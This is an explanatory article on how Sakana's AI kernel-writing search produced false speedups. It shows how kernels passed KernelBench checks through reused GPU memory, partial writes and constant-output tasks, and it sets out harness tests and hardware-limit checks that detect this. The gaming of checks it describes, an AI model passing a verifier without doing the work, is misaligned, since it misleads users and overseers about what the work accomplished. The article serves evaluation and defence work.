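Sakana blamed the false results on a "memory exploit in the evaluation code", according to the statement collected on Scrapbox. The likely explanation is that PyTorch had just computed the right answer and left it in GPU memory, and the kernel then received the same memory for its output, so the harness read PyTorch's answer as the kernel's. A kernel could then pass without computing anything, which would make it extremely fast.

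### How PyTorch reuses GPU memory

PyTorch stores each array of numbers, called a tensor, in a block of GPU memory. Getting a block from the GPU's driver or returning one is slow, and neural networks create and discard tensors constantly, so PyTorch uses a caching allocator to avoid most of these requests. When a program no longer needs a tensor, the allocator puts the tensor's block on a list of free blocks instead of returning it to the driver. When the program next needs memory, the allocator looks for the smallest free block that is large enough.

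A program that discards one tensor and then creates another of the same size will therefore often get the same block back. The block will still hold the old numbers, because the allocator does not erase free blocks. Erasing takes time, and most programs overwrite the old contents anyway.

The PyTorch function `torch.zeros` fills a block of memory with zeros, while `torch.empty` leaves its contents unchanged. Kernel writers usually choose `torch.empty`, since a correct kernel writes every element of its output and clearing the block first would waste time. For example, METR published a kernel by OpenAI's o1 that reserves its output with `torch.empty`, finds the position of the smallest value in each column of an array, and achieves a 2.19x speedup. Using `torch.empty` is therefore not a sign of cheating.

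### How an old answer passes as a new one

The table follows one block of memory through a faulty check. The operation has four output values, and all the numbers are invented.

| Step | Contents of the block |
|---|---|
| PyTorch runs the reference program and writes its answer | 3, 8, 5, 1 |
| The harness copies the answer elsewhere and discards the original, so the block is free | 3, 8, 5, 1 |
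| The candidate calls `torch.empty` for four values, and the allocator returns this block | 3, 8, 5, 1 |
| The candidate's kernel runs but writes nothing | 3, 8, 5, 1 |
| The harness compares the block with its copy, finds no difference and passes the kernel | 3, 8, 5, 1 |

The flaw depends on a spare copy of the answer in free memory. If the harness kept PyTorch's output where it was, that block would still be in use and the candidate would get a different one. But a harness can easily create a spare copy by moving the answer to the CPU's memory, as in the table, or by running the reference program twice and discarding one output. The reference program can also leave a copy behind if one of its intermediate results equals the final answer.

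The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calls this exploit "no-op kernels with memory reuse". A no-op ("no operation") kernel runs without doing the computation it is supposed to do, but it can still contain code. In the o1 kernel that METR printed, each thread first checks whether its column exists and stops if it doesn't. This is a normal precaution because a kernel often launches more threads than it needs. If a model got that check wrong, every thread could stop before writing anything, even though the rest of the code looked like a serious attempt.

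Suppose, using illustrative times chosen to match the published speedup of 150x, that PyTorch takes 750 microseconds and launching a kernel that does nothing takes 5. The harness divides 750 by 5 and reports 150x. It also reports a numerical error of exactly zero, because it has compared PyTorch's answer with a copy of that answer. If a working version of the kernel took 2,250 microseconds, its speedup would be 0.33x.

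The perfect match is suspicious because the output of a new matrix multiplication kernel usually differs from that of Nvidia's library by small rounding errors. A harness that reports only "pass" or "fail" doesn't show whether the match was exact. An exact match does not prove a fault, however, since ReLU involves no rounding, and a candidate that calls the same PyTorch function as the reference will normally give identical results.

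### How closely this matches the 150x kernel

Several pieces of evidence connect this flaw with the kernel main_horse tested. In its statement, Sakana gave the memory exploit as its example directly after crediting main_horse. Takano thought the check had wrongly accepted the result of the immediately preceding computation. METR had suspected the same mechanism, through `torch.empty`, in the result it discarded before Sakana's launch.

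Beyer's diagnosis also fits. He wrote that the original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way" (quoted in Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*). This sounds like a plausible kernel with a mistake that kept it from writing its output, rather than an empty one. But Beyer does not identify the faulty lines in the quoted remark, and Sakana does not name the kernel in its statement.

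If the kernel was for lower triangular matrices, as the 147x figure on Sakana's web page suggests, the task may have left a spare copy of the correct answer in memory. KernelBench's reference program for this task multiplies the two matrices in full, then calls a function that sets everything above the diagonal to zero and stores the result in a new block of memory. The block containing the full product is then free for reuse. The product of two lower triangular matrices already has only zeros above the diagonal, so the freed block also contains the correct answer. A candidate kernel that allocates a block of that size could receive this one, even if the harness keeps PyTorch's final output in memory.

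This is an inference from the reference program, and Sakana's statement does not give this much detail. It would help explain why the problem remained after Sakana threw out the early results that reused PyTorch's output, because a fix that protected only the final output would have left the intermediate product available.

The threefold slowdown needs a separate explanation, because a kernel that writes nothing and stops at once cannot take three times as long as PyTorch. Either the published kernel did more work in main_horse's test than in Sakana's, or someone repaired the kernel first. Beyer's phrase "orig code" suggests that he was comparing the published version with a corrected one, so a repair is more likely in his case. Kowatek reports the slowdown but does not specify which version it applies to.

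The 150x claim is false whether or not the slowdown belongs to a repaired kernel. If it does, the slowdown measures how fast Sakana's approach was once it worked, and the published version had no meaningful speedup because it did not compute its own answer.

Memory reuse is a weaker explanation for the "wildly different results" that Beyer noticed between Sakana's two benchmark runs, because a kernel that does nothing should take about the same time on every run. But when that time is only a few microseconds, a small delay can greatly change the reported speedup. In the example above, an extra 5 microseconds would cut it from 150x to 75x. A second fault, in the kernel or the timer, could also have caused the difference.

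### How many kernels were affected

Sakana said in its statement that the exploit worked "in a number of cases", but changed this to a small percentage of cases in the edited paper. It is unclear what this is a percentage of. One per cent would be about 170 of the roughly 17,000 kernels that passed the check, but only two or three of the 250 tasks.

Looking for absurdly high speedups would not settle the matter. A no-op kernel takes roughly the same time on every task, so its apparent speedup depends on how long PyTorch takes. Many tasks in the original KernelBench were very short. The next table uses running times that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab published for four of them on an H100, and again assumes that an empty launch takes 5 microseconds:

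| Task | Original running time | Apparent speedup of a no-op kernel |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 13 microseconds | 2.6x |
| Sum of an array's elements | 14.8 microseconds | 3.0x |
| Batch of matrix multiplications | 104 microseconds | 21x |
| Multiplication of two square matrices | 347 microseconds | 69x |

A reviewer who checked only the most extreme results would notice a 69x speedup on a matrix multiplication but miss a 2.6x speedup on ReLU, which looks plausible. The lab has since enlarged these tasks so that each takes several milliseconds, and the same no-op kernel would now score more than 700x on all four.

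Kernels that write only part of their output are even harder to count. They take longer than an empty launch, so their speedups can stand out even less, and old values in the unwritten part can supply the rest of the correct answer.

Outside researchers have reviewed part of the archive to compare Sakana's system with a newer one. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports the comparison, which covers 59 KernelBench problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the code of the fastest kernel that Sakana had marked correct. If they judged that it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest.

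This made the comparison fairer, but it cannot supply the missing count, because the researchers stopped at the first acceptable kernel for each problem and did not examine every kernel that had passed. They also read the code without running it, which makes a blatant no-op easy to spot but can miss a subtle indexing error. For the kernels they accepted, they used the speedups Sakana had recorded. If one of those kernels had passed only because of old data in memory, its false speedup would have gone into the comparison.

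Outsiders could find out which kernels fail by rerunning the whole archive with a check that prevents memory reuse. They would also need Sakana's original harness to show that each of those kernels had passed because of memory reuse.

### Three simple tests

Three small changes to the harness could have exposed the flaw: running the candidate before the reference, filling memory with invalid values, and changing the inputs at the right moment. Each removes the old answer or makes it wrong, but none catches every faulty kernel:

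| Faulty kernel | Candidate first | Invalid values | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication that writes nothing | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Softmax that writes 0.3% of its output | Missed if the rest of the block contains zeros | Caught | Missed |
| Softmax that writes only zeros | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Task whose correct output is always 1, with a kernel that writes nothing | Caught | Caught | Missed |

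The easiest change is to run the candidate kernel before PyTorch computes the answer. A kernel that writes nothing then returns whatever was already in its block of memory, which for a matrix multiplication will almost certainly be wrong.

The change works only in a fresh process. In a second round with the same inputs, free memory may still hold the reference's answer from the first. The same can happen when a harness tests several candidates one after another. If one computes the correct answer, the next may be given memory that still holds it. Sakana's search tested candidates in batches of four, so a harness that ran a whole batch in one process would have needed to guard against this. Starting a new process for each candidate solves the problem but adds a few seconds of loading time.

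For the second test, the harness fills free memory with NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, before the candidate runs. NaN doesn't equal any number, so the comparison fails if even one remains in the output. This test is stricter than running the candidate first because it also detects a kernel that fills most of its output and skips the rest.

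The harness has to fill the right block, however, and a reference program may leave several free blocks of the same size, any of which the candidate could receive. PyTorch's deterministic mode, meant for making results repeatable, is more dependable because it makes `torch.empty` fill new blocks with NaN automatically. Sakana used PyTorch 2.5.1, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, and that version already had this option. Filling memory takes time, so a harness should use the mode when checking answers and switch it off for timing.

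The o1 kernel that METR printed returns positions in an array, which are integers. Integer types have no NaN value, so a tester would have to fill the kernel's output with an impossible position instead, such as −1.

Clearing memory with zeros can still let a wrong kernel pass, because zeros can be close enough to the right answer. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes such a case on KernelBench's softmax task. Softmax turns each row of an array into positive numbers that add up to 1. The rows in this task have 393,216 elements, so a typical correct value is about 0.0000025. KernelBench's tolerance of 0.01 is about four thousand times as large, so an output of all zeros passes.

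One generated kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output on this task. Its rows added up to 0.0026 instead of 1, yet it passed with a speedup of 283x. The check would have caught the error if the unwritten 99.7% had contained NaNs, but not if it had contained zeros. A kernel that wrote zeros everywhere would overwrite the NaNs and pass all three tests. A stricter tolerance is not always enough either. In their later paper, Lange and colleagues used a threshold of 0.00001, which is still four times the typical correct value on this task.

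The third test runs the candidate on different inputs from those PyTorch has just used, so an old answer left in memory will be wrong. The harness should run the reference on one set of inputs, then the candidate on a second set, and only then the reference on the second set to get the answer for comparison. If it runs the reference on the new inputs first, the correct answer will already be in memory when the candidate runs. For this reason, KernelBench's five sets of random inputs don't protect against memory reuse by themselves, and a no-op kernel can pass all five.

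Testing with new inputs also fails to help when the correct output hardly depends on them. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found original KernelBench tasks that applied softmax to a single averaged value, which always gives 1, so an answer left over from earlier inputs is still correct. METR removed tasks whose outputs varied too little, because a program could store one answer and return it every time. It repaired some of the others by varying the networks' weights as well as their inputs.

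These tests would have added little computing time, since Sakana already timed each kernel over 2,000 runs and all three tests together need only a handful more. However, they address only leftover answers, not other ways to cheat a harness, such as tampering with the timer. No correctness test caught the softmax kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output, either. The researchers investigated it only because no GPU could move the required data fast enough for a 283x speedup.

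## Checking a speedup against hardware limits and a fair baseline

A GPU's specifications set a shortest possible time for any task, so a reader can test many claimed speedups without the code. This kind of calculation exposed the 283x softmax kernel, and Dao made a similar comparison on launch day. It catches kernels that skip required computation, but not correct kernels that beat an inefficient reference program, and KernelBench had many such programs.

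### The hardware limit

A kernel has to do arithmetic and to move data in and out of the GPU's main memory. Each takes a minimum time:

- Arithmetic time is the number of operations divided by the GPU's peak operations per second.
- Memory time is the number of bytes moved divided by the memory bandwidth, the most bytes the GPU can move per second.

A GPU can compute and move data at the same time, but a kernel can't finish until both are done. Its minimum runtime is therefore the larger of the compute time and the data-movement time, not their sum.

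The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an H100 in BF16, a format that uses two bytes per number. Each element of the answer needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, which makes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations in total. The H100 can do about 990 trillion BF16 operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. The kernel also has to read two matrices and write one, about 96 MB of data, which takes 0.029 ms at 3.35 TB per second. The hardware limit is the longer of these two times, 0.138 ms, and a kernel measured at less than that has not done the full multiplication.

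The limit is a best-case time because it assumes that the GPU always works at its peak rate, reads each number from main memory only once and needs no time to launch the kernel. Good kernels usually take longer, and the lab advises a closer look even at a kernel that exactly reaches the limit.

Dividing PyTorch's time by the hardware limit gives the largest speedup that a correct kernel could achieve. If PyTorch took 0.2 ms for the multiplication above, the maximum would be about 1.45x, and a faster baseline would lower it.

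The calculation has to use the task's precision. KernelBench's tasks normally use 32-bit numbers, for which the H100's ordinary arithmetic units peak at about 67 trillion operations per second. That raises the minimum time for the same multiplication to 2.05 ms. A kernel that silently converted its inputs to BF16 could be up to 15 times as fast, but at the expense of accuracy. A kernel can also appear to beat the memory limit if its inputs are small enough to stay in the GPU's fast cache between timing runs.

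Sakana's claimed 150x speedup exceeds what the hardware allows if, as seems likely, the kernel multiplied triangular matrices. Suppose they were 4096×4096 and PyTorch took 2.77 ms, its time for a full multiplication of that size on Sakana's H100. A 150x speedup would cut this to 0.018 ms. Even a kernel that skipped every unnecessary zero would still have about 23 billion operations to do, which take at least 0.34 ms in 32-bit arithmetic, so the largest possible speedup would be about 8x. In BF16, the arithmetic would still take 0.023 ms. Even with a better algorithm, reading the inputs and writing the answer would take 0.04 ms.

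### A correct speedup of 51x

In their later paper, Lange and colleagues print a kernel that ran the diagonal-matrix task 51.159 times as fast as PyTorch eager. They include it among their examples of kernels that exploit KernelBench, although it returns the right answer and does all the work the answer requires.

The February archive contains similar kernels. One of its pages, Sakana AI's *12_Matmul_with_diagonal_matrices_adaptive_diag_matmul_base*, lists the task size, code and measured speed. The inputs are a full 4096×4096 matrix and a list of 4,096 numbers that form the diagonal of a second matrix. The kernel uses the row-scaling shortcut that earlier models had found, while the reference program builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies the two matrices.

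The page rounds the kernel's time to 0.05 ms. The speedups it lists for this kernel and slightly slower ones imply 0.051 ms, against 2.77 ms for PyTorch. Both are consistent with the hardware:

| | Reference: full multiplication | Kernel: row scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operations | 137 billion | 17 million |
| Minimum arithmetic time | 2.05 ms | Under 0.001 ms |
| Data moved | 201 MB | 134 MB |
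| Minimum memory time | 0.060 ms | 0.040 ms |
| Hardware limit | 2.05 ms | 0.040 ms |
| Measured time | 2.77 ms | 0.051 ms |

The table leaves out the time PyTorch needs to build the diagonal matrix, which is small by comparison. PyTorch's multiplication ran at about three quarters of the H100's peak speed, so Nvidia's library was efficient. The reference program was wasteful because it performed 8,192 times as many operations as necessary. The kernel's speedup was much smaller than 8,192x because it soon reached the memory limit.

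Sakana's profiling data confirm that the kernel did its work. Memory traffic was 2.63 TB per second, which over 0.051 ms comes to 134 MB, the amount that row scaling requires. A kernel that did nothing would have moved almost no data. Eighteen kernels on the page tie for first place at 54.40x, as one would expect when the memory limit leaves little to optimise.

In this example, a reviewer who calculated the hardware limit from the reference program's operations would get 2.05 ms and reject all of these legitimate kernels as impossibly fast. The calculation has to start from the least work that the answer requires, and finding that minimum can take some mathematical insight.

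A fair baseline would be a PyTorch program that scales the rows directly. It would move the same 134 MB and have the same limit of 0.040 ms. Even at that limit, it would be only about 1.3 times as fast as Sakana's kernel, and PyTorch is usually efficient at simple operations like this one. Against this baseline, the kernel's 54x speedup would probably shrink to about 1x.

The kernel in the later paper also depends on the size of the test matrix. As printed, it writes a zero whenever a thread's position falls outside the matrix. This never happens with 4,096 columns, because the kernel handles columns in groups of 128, which divides 4,096 evenly. With 4,100 columns, the stray zeros could overwrite the start of the next row. KernelBench allows a kernel to depend on the matrix size, but a user who copied this one into another program could get wrong answers.

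### One trick, many speedups

Other systems have since found the same shortcut, among them *SemRep* (2026), *CUDA Agent* (2026), *KernelZero* (2026) and *KernelOPT* (2026). Their reported speedups differ widely:

| Source | Speedup | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 13x | PyTorch reference |
| *SemRep* | 13.2x | PyTorch reference, on an L40S GPU |
| *KernelZero* | 13.59x | PyTorch reference |
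| Lange and colleagues, later paper | 51.159x | PyTorch eager |
| Sakana AI, February archive | 54.40x | PyTorch eager |
| *CUDA Agent* | 73.31x | torch.compile |
| *KernelOPT* | 88.63x | PyTorch reference |

The choice of GPU can matter more than the kernel, so this table should not be read as a record of progress. An L40S has about a quarter of the H100's memory bandwidth and somewhat more ordinary 32-bit arithmetic power. Row scaling, which depends on memory bandwidth, is therefore slower on the L40S, but the full multiplication, which depends on arithmetic, is not. This reduces row scaling's speedup over the full multiplication.

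*SemRep* makes a fairer comparison by running an older kernel on the same L40S. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that kernel for the original KernelBench leaderboard. It reached 12.2x, so the newer system improved on it by only 8%. The difference in hardware probably explains much of the apparent jump from 13x to Sakana's 54x.

*KernelOPT* warns that its 88.63x speedup is specific to this task and doesn't measure faster matrix multiplication in general. The original launch paper needed the same warning. In its abstract, Lange and colleagues named diagonal matrix multiplication as one of two examples of speedups of at least 50x, without mentioning the reference program.

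### Choosing between PyTorch baselines

On the diagonal task, torch.compile did not remove this kind of waste. Sakana's kernel was 55.46 times as fast as the compiled program, which therefore took about 2.83 ms, slightly longer than eager execution.

*Benchmarking the Linear Algebra Awareness of TensorFlow and PyTorch* (2022) documented the underlying problem three years before the launch. It tested the ordinary multiplication operator on triangular, diagonal and tridiagonal matrices, the last of which have nonzero values only on the diagonal and the two lines next to it. Neither library took advantage of the zeros. Compared with specialised routines called through SciPy, a scientific computing library, ordinary multiplication took about 1.7 times as long for triangular matrices, twice as long for tridiagonal ones and four times as long for diagonal ones. Programmers who know that a matrix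 has such a structure have to write code that uses it.

On other tasks, the choice between eager and torch.compile can reverse the result. The later paper by Lange and colleagues gives these speedups for two kernels on an H100:

| Operation | Over PyTorch eager | Over torch.compile |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, a rescaling step used in language models | 12.52x | 0.18x |
| Cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error used in training | 0.91x | 24.87x |

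Each kernel shows a large speedup over one baseline and a slowdown against the other. For LayerNorm, torch.compile was about 70 times as fast as eager, so a user could have gained far more from the compiler than from Sakana's kernel. For cross-entropy, torch.compile was about 27 times slower than eager. An engineer would use the faster baseline for each operation, and neither kernel beats it. Anyone reporting a speedup should therefore time both baselines and compare the kernel with the faster one.

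Even the faster of the two may be far from the best available code. METR cautioned that KernelBench's starting programs are naive PyTorch rather than heavily optimised CUDA. They resemble a small research group's code more than that of a company running a model at large scale, so a speedup over them can save the group money without helping the company.

### A convolution with a constant answer

The other kernel that Lange and colleagues print as an example of exploitation ran 123.603 times as fast as PyTorch eager. Its task is the thirteenth in Level 2, a sequence of six operations:

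1. Apply a transposed 3D convolution, which enlarges a three-dimensional image and produces 16 output channels.
2. Average the 16 channels into one.
3. Add a bias, a constant that the network has learned.
4. Apply softmax across the channels.
5. Apply tanh, a function that squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1.
6. Multiply by 2.

The averaging leaves only one channel, and the softmax of a single number is always 1. The last two steps then give 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.523, for every one of the roughly two million output values, whatever the image contains.

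The kernel contains nested loops for the convolution, but it discards their result and writes the constant. Since nothing uses the result, the compiler can delete the loops. Writing two million identical 32-bit numbers takes about 0.002 ms on an H100. The convolution requires about 1.8 billion operations, which take at least 0.027 ms in 32-bit arithmetic. In practice PyTorch will take much longer, partly because it writes all 16 channels to memory before averaging them. A speedup of more than 100x is therefore physically possible.

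Sakana's system had already found this shortcut before the launch. Sakana AI's *13_ConvTranspose3d_Mean_Add_Softmax_Tanh_Scalingconvtranspose3d_smem_base*, another page from the February archive, contains a kernel that writes the same constant. The code includes a comment that softmax over a single element gives 1. A folder name in the page's data suggests that the search ran on 3 February 2025, more than two weeks before the launch.

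The compiler had almost certainly removed the convolution, judging by two results on the same page. An automatic code checker warned that the program never reads the value it calculates just before writing the constant. The profiler recorded memory traffic of only 0.4 GB per second, compared with more than 2,600 GB per second for the diagonal kernel. At 0.4 GB per second, the kernel would need about 21 ms just to read its 8.4 MB input, far longer than it could plausibly have run.

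The shortcut probably contributed to Sakana's publicity. The launch paper's abstract gives two examples of speedups of at least 50x, diagonal matrices and "fused 3D convolutions". A reader would naturally take the second to mean that the system had made convolutions much faster, but the fast kernel in this task doesn't perform a convolution.

### Cheating or a badly chosen task?

Lange and colleagues put "cheating" in quotation marks when they describe these kernels. They object that the softmax kernel hard-codes 1.0. There are reasonable arguments for and against calling these kernels cheating.

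The kernel can be defended because it gives the right answer for every ordinary input of the correct size, not just for the test inputs. (Infinite or undefined values are an exception, because PyTorch would pass the undefined result on.) The softmax kernel doesn't rely on the test's particular values, so it is legitimate under the rule that Zhang and colleagues used to reject GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel. Compilers routinely make the same kind of simplification, which programmers welcome.

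A system can also find this shortcut by reasoning openly about the task. *2.13. 3D Transposed Convolution and Sequential Activations*, a page from another kernel-writing project, shows a model working through the six operations and concluding that the output is constant. The model then wrote a short kernel that fills the output with that constant and does no convolution, reaching a 100.64x speedup.

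The argument against the kernel is that it doesn't serve the benchmark's purpose, which was to test whether models could speed up sequences of operations like those in real networks. No real network needs a convolution whose result it discards, and noticing the constant doesn't help with a network in which the convolution matters. Sakana's versions are also harder to read than the 100.64x one, because a reviewer has to read many lines of convolution code before reaching the line that makes them irrelevant.

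It is more accurate to call the task bad and the kernel correct. A programmer asked to speed up this exact program should replace it with the constant. The mistake was treating the resulting speedup as evidence about convolutions. Fixing the memory exploit would not have changed this speedup.

### Tasks too short to time

Even a sensible task can be too small to be a useful test. Dao pointed out to the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab that dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks took only microseconds on an H100. At that scale, launching a kernel can take longer than running it, so the measured speedup is weak evidence of the code's quality.

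Launch overhead can make a kernel's improvement look smaller than it is. Suppose each launch takes 5 microseconds and PyTorch's kernel then computes for 8 microseconds. A new kernel that computes twice as fast takes 9 microseconds in total instead of 13, so its measured speedup is 1.44x rather than 2x.

Launch overhead can also exaggerate a speedup. Suppose PyTorch runs five operations one after another, each with a 5-microsecond launch and 1 microsecond of computing, for a total of 30 microseconds. A kernel that combines them needs only one launch, so it takes 10 microseconds even if it computes no faster. That is a 3x speedup, and the gain is real for a user whose inputs are this small. But if each operation took 1 ms to compute, the same change would give a speedup of 1.004x.

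KernelBench v0.1 resized the tasks in Levels 1 and 2 so that each would take between 1 and 15 ms on an H100. It enlarged most of the short ones and shrank those that took longer than 15 ms. ReLU's running time rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms, and that of square matrix multiplication from 0.347 ms to 3.81 ms. If a kernel launch takes 5 microseconds, launch overhead falls from 38% of ReLU's running time to less than 0.1%.

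Resizing also makes the hardware limit more useful. The limit ignores launch overhead, so for a very short task it allows speedups that no separately launched kernel could reach. The overhead hardly matters for a task that takes several milliseconds.

### METR's audit

On 14 February 2025, six days before Sakana's launch, METR published an audit of KernelBench along with the results of its own kernel-writing agent. It had filtered out tasks with any of three faults:

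- All the outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01. Rounding errors could then be as large as the differences the check was supposed to detect.
- The outputs barely changed when the random inputs changed.
- The outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension of the array, which made the task unrealistically easy.

The filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks. Later sources put the number at 43 (the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab) and about 40 (Lange and colleagues).

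Some of the removed tasks had constant answers, such as the mean of a softmax, which depends only on how many numbers there are. Others used an operation outside its useful range. For example, if the inputs follow a standard normal distribution, subtracting 2 and then applying ReLU makes about 98% of the outputs zero. Averages over large random arrays were also a problem because they come out almost the same every time.

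METR also found recurrent networks that kept their internal state between runs, so the same input could give different outputs. It changed these to take the state as an input. One of Sakana's advertised results, the 7.02x speedup on VanillaRNNHidden, came from this family of tasks.

In its audit, METR also replaced KernelBench's timer with a standard one from Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. It excluded 17 solutions that used CUDA streams (separate queues of work on the GPU) because a timer that measures one queue can miss work in another.

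After these corrections, METR measured an average speedup of 1.81x for o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. The best kernels from all the models sped up 93% of the problems by more than 5%, but only 5.4% of problems reached 6.5x. The largest speedup on any problem was 30x. METR concluded from these results that models could already save users money.

However, the audit's three filters checked only the numbers a task produced, so they could not detect a wasteful reference program whose output was normal. They would catch the softmax task, whose output never changes, but not the diagonal-matrix task. METR acknowledged the naive baselines as a limitation and warned that some of the remaining tasks were probably still flawed.

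### Repairing the tasks

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired tasks where it could and replaced only those it considered unfixable. In Level 2, it fixed sequences with steps that cancelled out or had no effect, such as applying softmax after an average that left only one value, enlarging an image and then shrinking it, or normalising a second time. In Level 1, it corrected loss functions and scaling factors that pushed outputs towards zero. In Level 3, it made the recurrent networks take their state as input and return it as output.

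The lab kept some of the odd operations that METR had flagged, arguing that real programs contain them too. This is a good argument, since real PyTorch code is often wasteful and a tool that finds the waste is valuable. But a benchmark that includes such code should report those gains separately, because finding a redundant step and writing a fast kernel are different skills. The diagonal-matrix task is still in use, as the 2026 results show.

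### From 3.13x to 1.49x

Sakana's original evaluation included the flawed tasks. For their later paper, Lange and colleagues ran a redesigned system on all 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2. When they removed the tasks they considered contaminated, the average speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x.

Their filters extended METR's. Besides testing the range and variation of the outputs, they measured how much the output depended on the input and had Claude Sonnet 3.7 look for inefficient or redundant reference programs. Their tables list 88 contaminated tasks, 19 in Level 1 and 69 in Level 2, which leaves 112. The diagonal-matrix task failed only the test for an inefficient baseline, while the softmax task failed four of the five tests.

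Two extreme results could account for roughly half of the fall. If 3.13x is an arithmetic mean that includes the 51x and 123.6x kernels, removing those two would lower it to about 2.28x. On the same assumption, the 88 contaminated tasks had an average speedup of about 5.2x.

The 1.49x figure depends heavily on one language model's judgement. Of the 88 tasks, 62 failed no numerical test and were excluded only because Claude had found the baseline inefficient. Some of these decisions look right, such as the one on the diagonal task, but others are doubtful. One excluded task is the multiplication of two symmetric matrices, whose product is generally not symmetric, so a kernel can't skip half of the answer. Another is GELU, a common activation function, written out in several steps. Fusing those steps is a standard way to speed up real code, so excluding the task may hide a legitimate gain.

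It is tempting to set these averages beside the median of 1.52x from the launch, but they measure different things:

| Result | System | Tasks | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81x | METR's agent with o3-mini | KernelBench after METR's changes | Geometric mean, with failures counted as 1x |
| 1.52x | Sakana's original system | The 186 of 250 tasks where it at least matched PyTorch | Median |
| 3.13x | Sakana's redesigned system | All 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 | Average of an unspecified kind |
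| 1.49x | Sakana's redesigned system | The tasks left after filtering | Average of an unspecified kind |

To find out how much of the 1.52x was real, someone would have to rerun the February kernels with a sound check and a fair baseline, then take the median over the same tasks. The similar figure of 1.49x does not show that the original result survived, because the redesigned system used newer models and a stricter correctness check, and because a few enormous speedups barely change a median but can more than double an average. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x also does not show that half of the original speedup was false, since none of the February kernels went into that calculation.

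## How automated search turns a checking error into a headline

Sakana's system generated 40 candidate kernels per task and kept the fastest one that passed the check. A kernel that skips its work usually runs faster than one that does it. If the check wrongly passes even one of the 40, the system will probably select it, so a rare checking error can spoil a large share of the final results.

### A worked example

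Suppose that a search tries 40 candidate kernels for each task, that 1% of candidates are incorrect but pass the check with an apparent speedup of 100x, and that the best correct candidate for each task reaches 1.5x. The chance that a task has no incorrect candidates that pass is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 67%. In the remaining 33% of tasks, the search selects an incorrect kernel as the fastest. The mean speedup is then 0.33 × 100 + 0.67 × 1.5, or about 34x, while the median stays at 1.5x.

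A reviewer who sampled the candidates at random would find a false pass only once in a hundred, but users of the system see only the winners, a third of which are false passes.

A longer search makes the problem worse:

| Candidates per task | Tasks with a false winner | Mean speedup | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.5x | 1.5x |
| 10 | 10% | 11x | 1.5x |
| 40 | 33% | 34x | 1.5x |
| 100 | 63% | 64x | 100x |
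| 300 | 95% | 95x | 100x |

At 69 candidates, false kernels rank first in more than half of the tasks, and the median speedup rises to 100x. A median therefore protects against this error only while the search is short or the error is rare. METR made 300 attempts per problem with most models, which is one reason its manual inspection of the results mattered.

The example treats every candidate as an independent draw, but real searches differ in two ways. First, some tasks are easier to exploit than others. If all the false passes fell on 5% of the tasks, where one candidate in five passed falsely, nearly all of those tasks would have a false winner, the other 95% would have none, and the mean speedup would be only 6.4x. Second, feedback raises the mean. Sakana's prompts included the fastest kernels so far, so a kernel that passed falsely in an early round became the best example for the next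 one, and kernels derived from it could inherit the fault.

Repeating the measurement doesn't help much either. During training, *CUDA-L1* retests any speedup above 3x on another GPU of the same type and accepts it only if the two results differ by less than 10%. This removes random timing errors, but a kernel that skips its work on one GPU will skip it on the other too, so the two results will agree.

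### How publicity selects again

The search picks one winner per task, and then someone chooses which of the 250 winners to mention. Suppose the check is a hundred times better than in the example, so that only one candidate in 10,000 passes falsely. With 40 candidates for each of the 250 tasks, there are 10,000 candidates, and the chance of at least one false winner is 63%. On average, one task is affected. The expected mean speedup is 1.9x and the median is still 1.5x, so both are roughly right. But the claim "up to 100x" would be false in most such searches.

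Sakana's median speedup over all tasks was 1.34x, but its launch post featured the range 10–100x, and Halfacree's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* put that range in the headline. A later report, carried by Kowatek, said Sakana had claimed to speed up the training of certain AI models by as much as 100 times, although Sakana had never tested training. Each writer only had to choose the most interesting number available, not invent one.

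Large numbers also keep circulating after they are corrected. On 24 February, Clark quoted the 10–100x figure in the same item that described some of the kernels as bogus.

Some kernels at the top of such a ranking give the right answers, as Sakana's diagonal-matrix and constant-output kernels did. Picking the largest speedups selects for wasteful reference programs as well as checking errors, and it leaves out the 1.3x and 1.5x speedups a user would most often get.

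### Who or what failed

Sakana attributed the false results to the search. In its statement, as collected on Scrapbox, it warned that evolutionary optimisation with language models can "find ways to trick the verification sandbox". There is a good case for this account. Nobody at Sakana wrote the exploit, and a flaw that affects one candidate in a hundred would do little damage if a programmer were testing a single kernel. The flaw reached the top of the results because the search made thousands of attempts and always favoured the fastest.

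Beyer, Gu and Dao blamed the researchers. People write the checks that a search exploits and decide whether to publish its results. Even without knowing about the exploit, the researchers could have seen the inconsistent benchmark runs that Beyer pointed out and the impossible speeds that Dao noticed. Anyone who runs a large search should expect errors in its top results and check those results by hand first. One outsider did so on launch day. NIST, the US standards agency, also holds evaluators responsible for their scoring functions, which "must capture the evaluator's intent and resist gaming or subversion".

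A third explanation is that KernelBench itself was unsound. The best evidence is in *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a model trained to write kernels. It reports the memory-reuse flaw in KernelBench's own harness, which ran the reference program just before the candidate. If Sakana's harness used the same order, its flaw came from a benchmark that many other groups trusted. KernelBench also supplied the diagonal-matrix and constant-output tasks.

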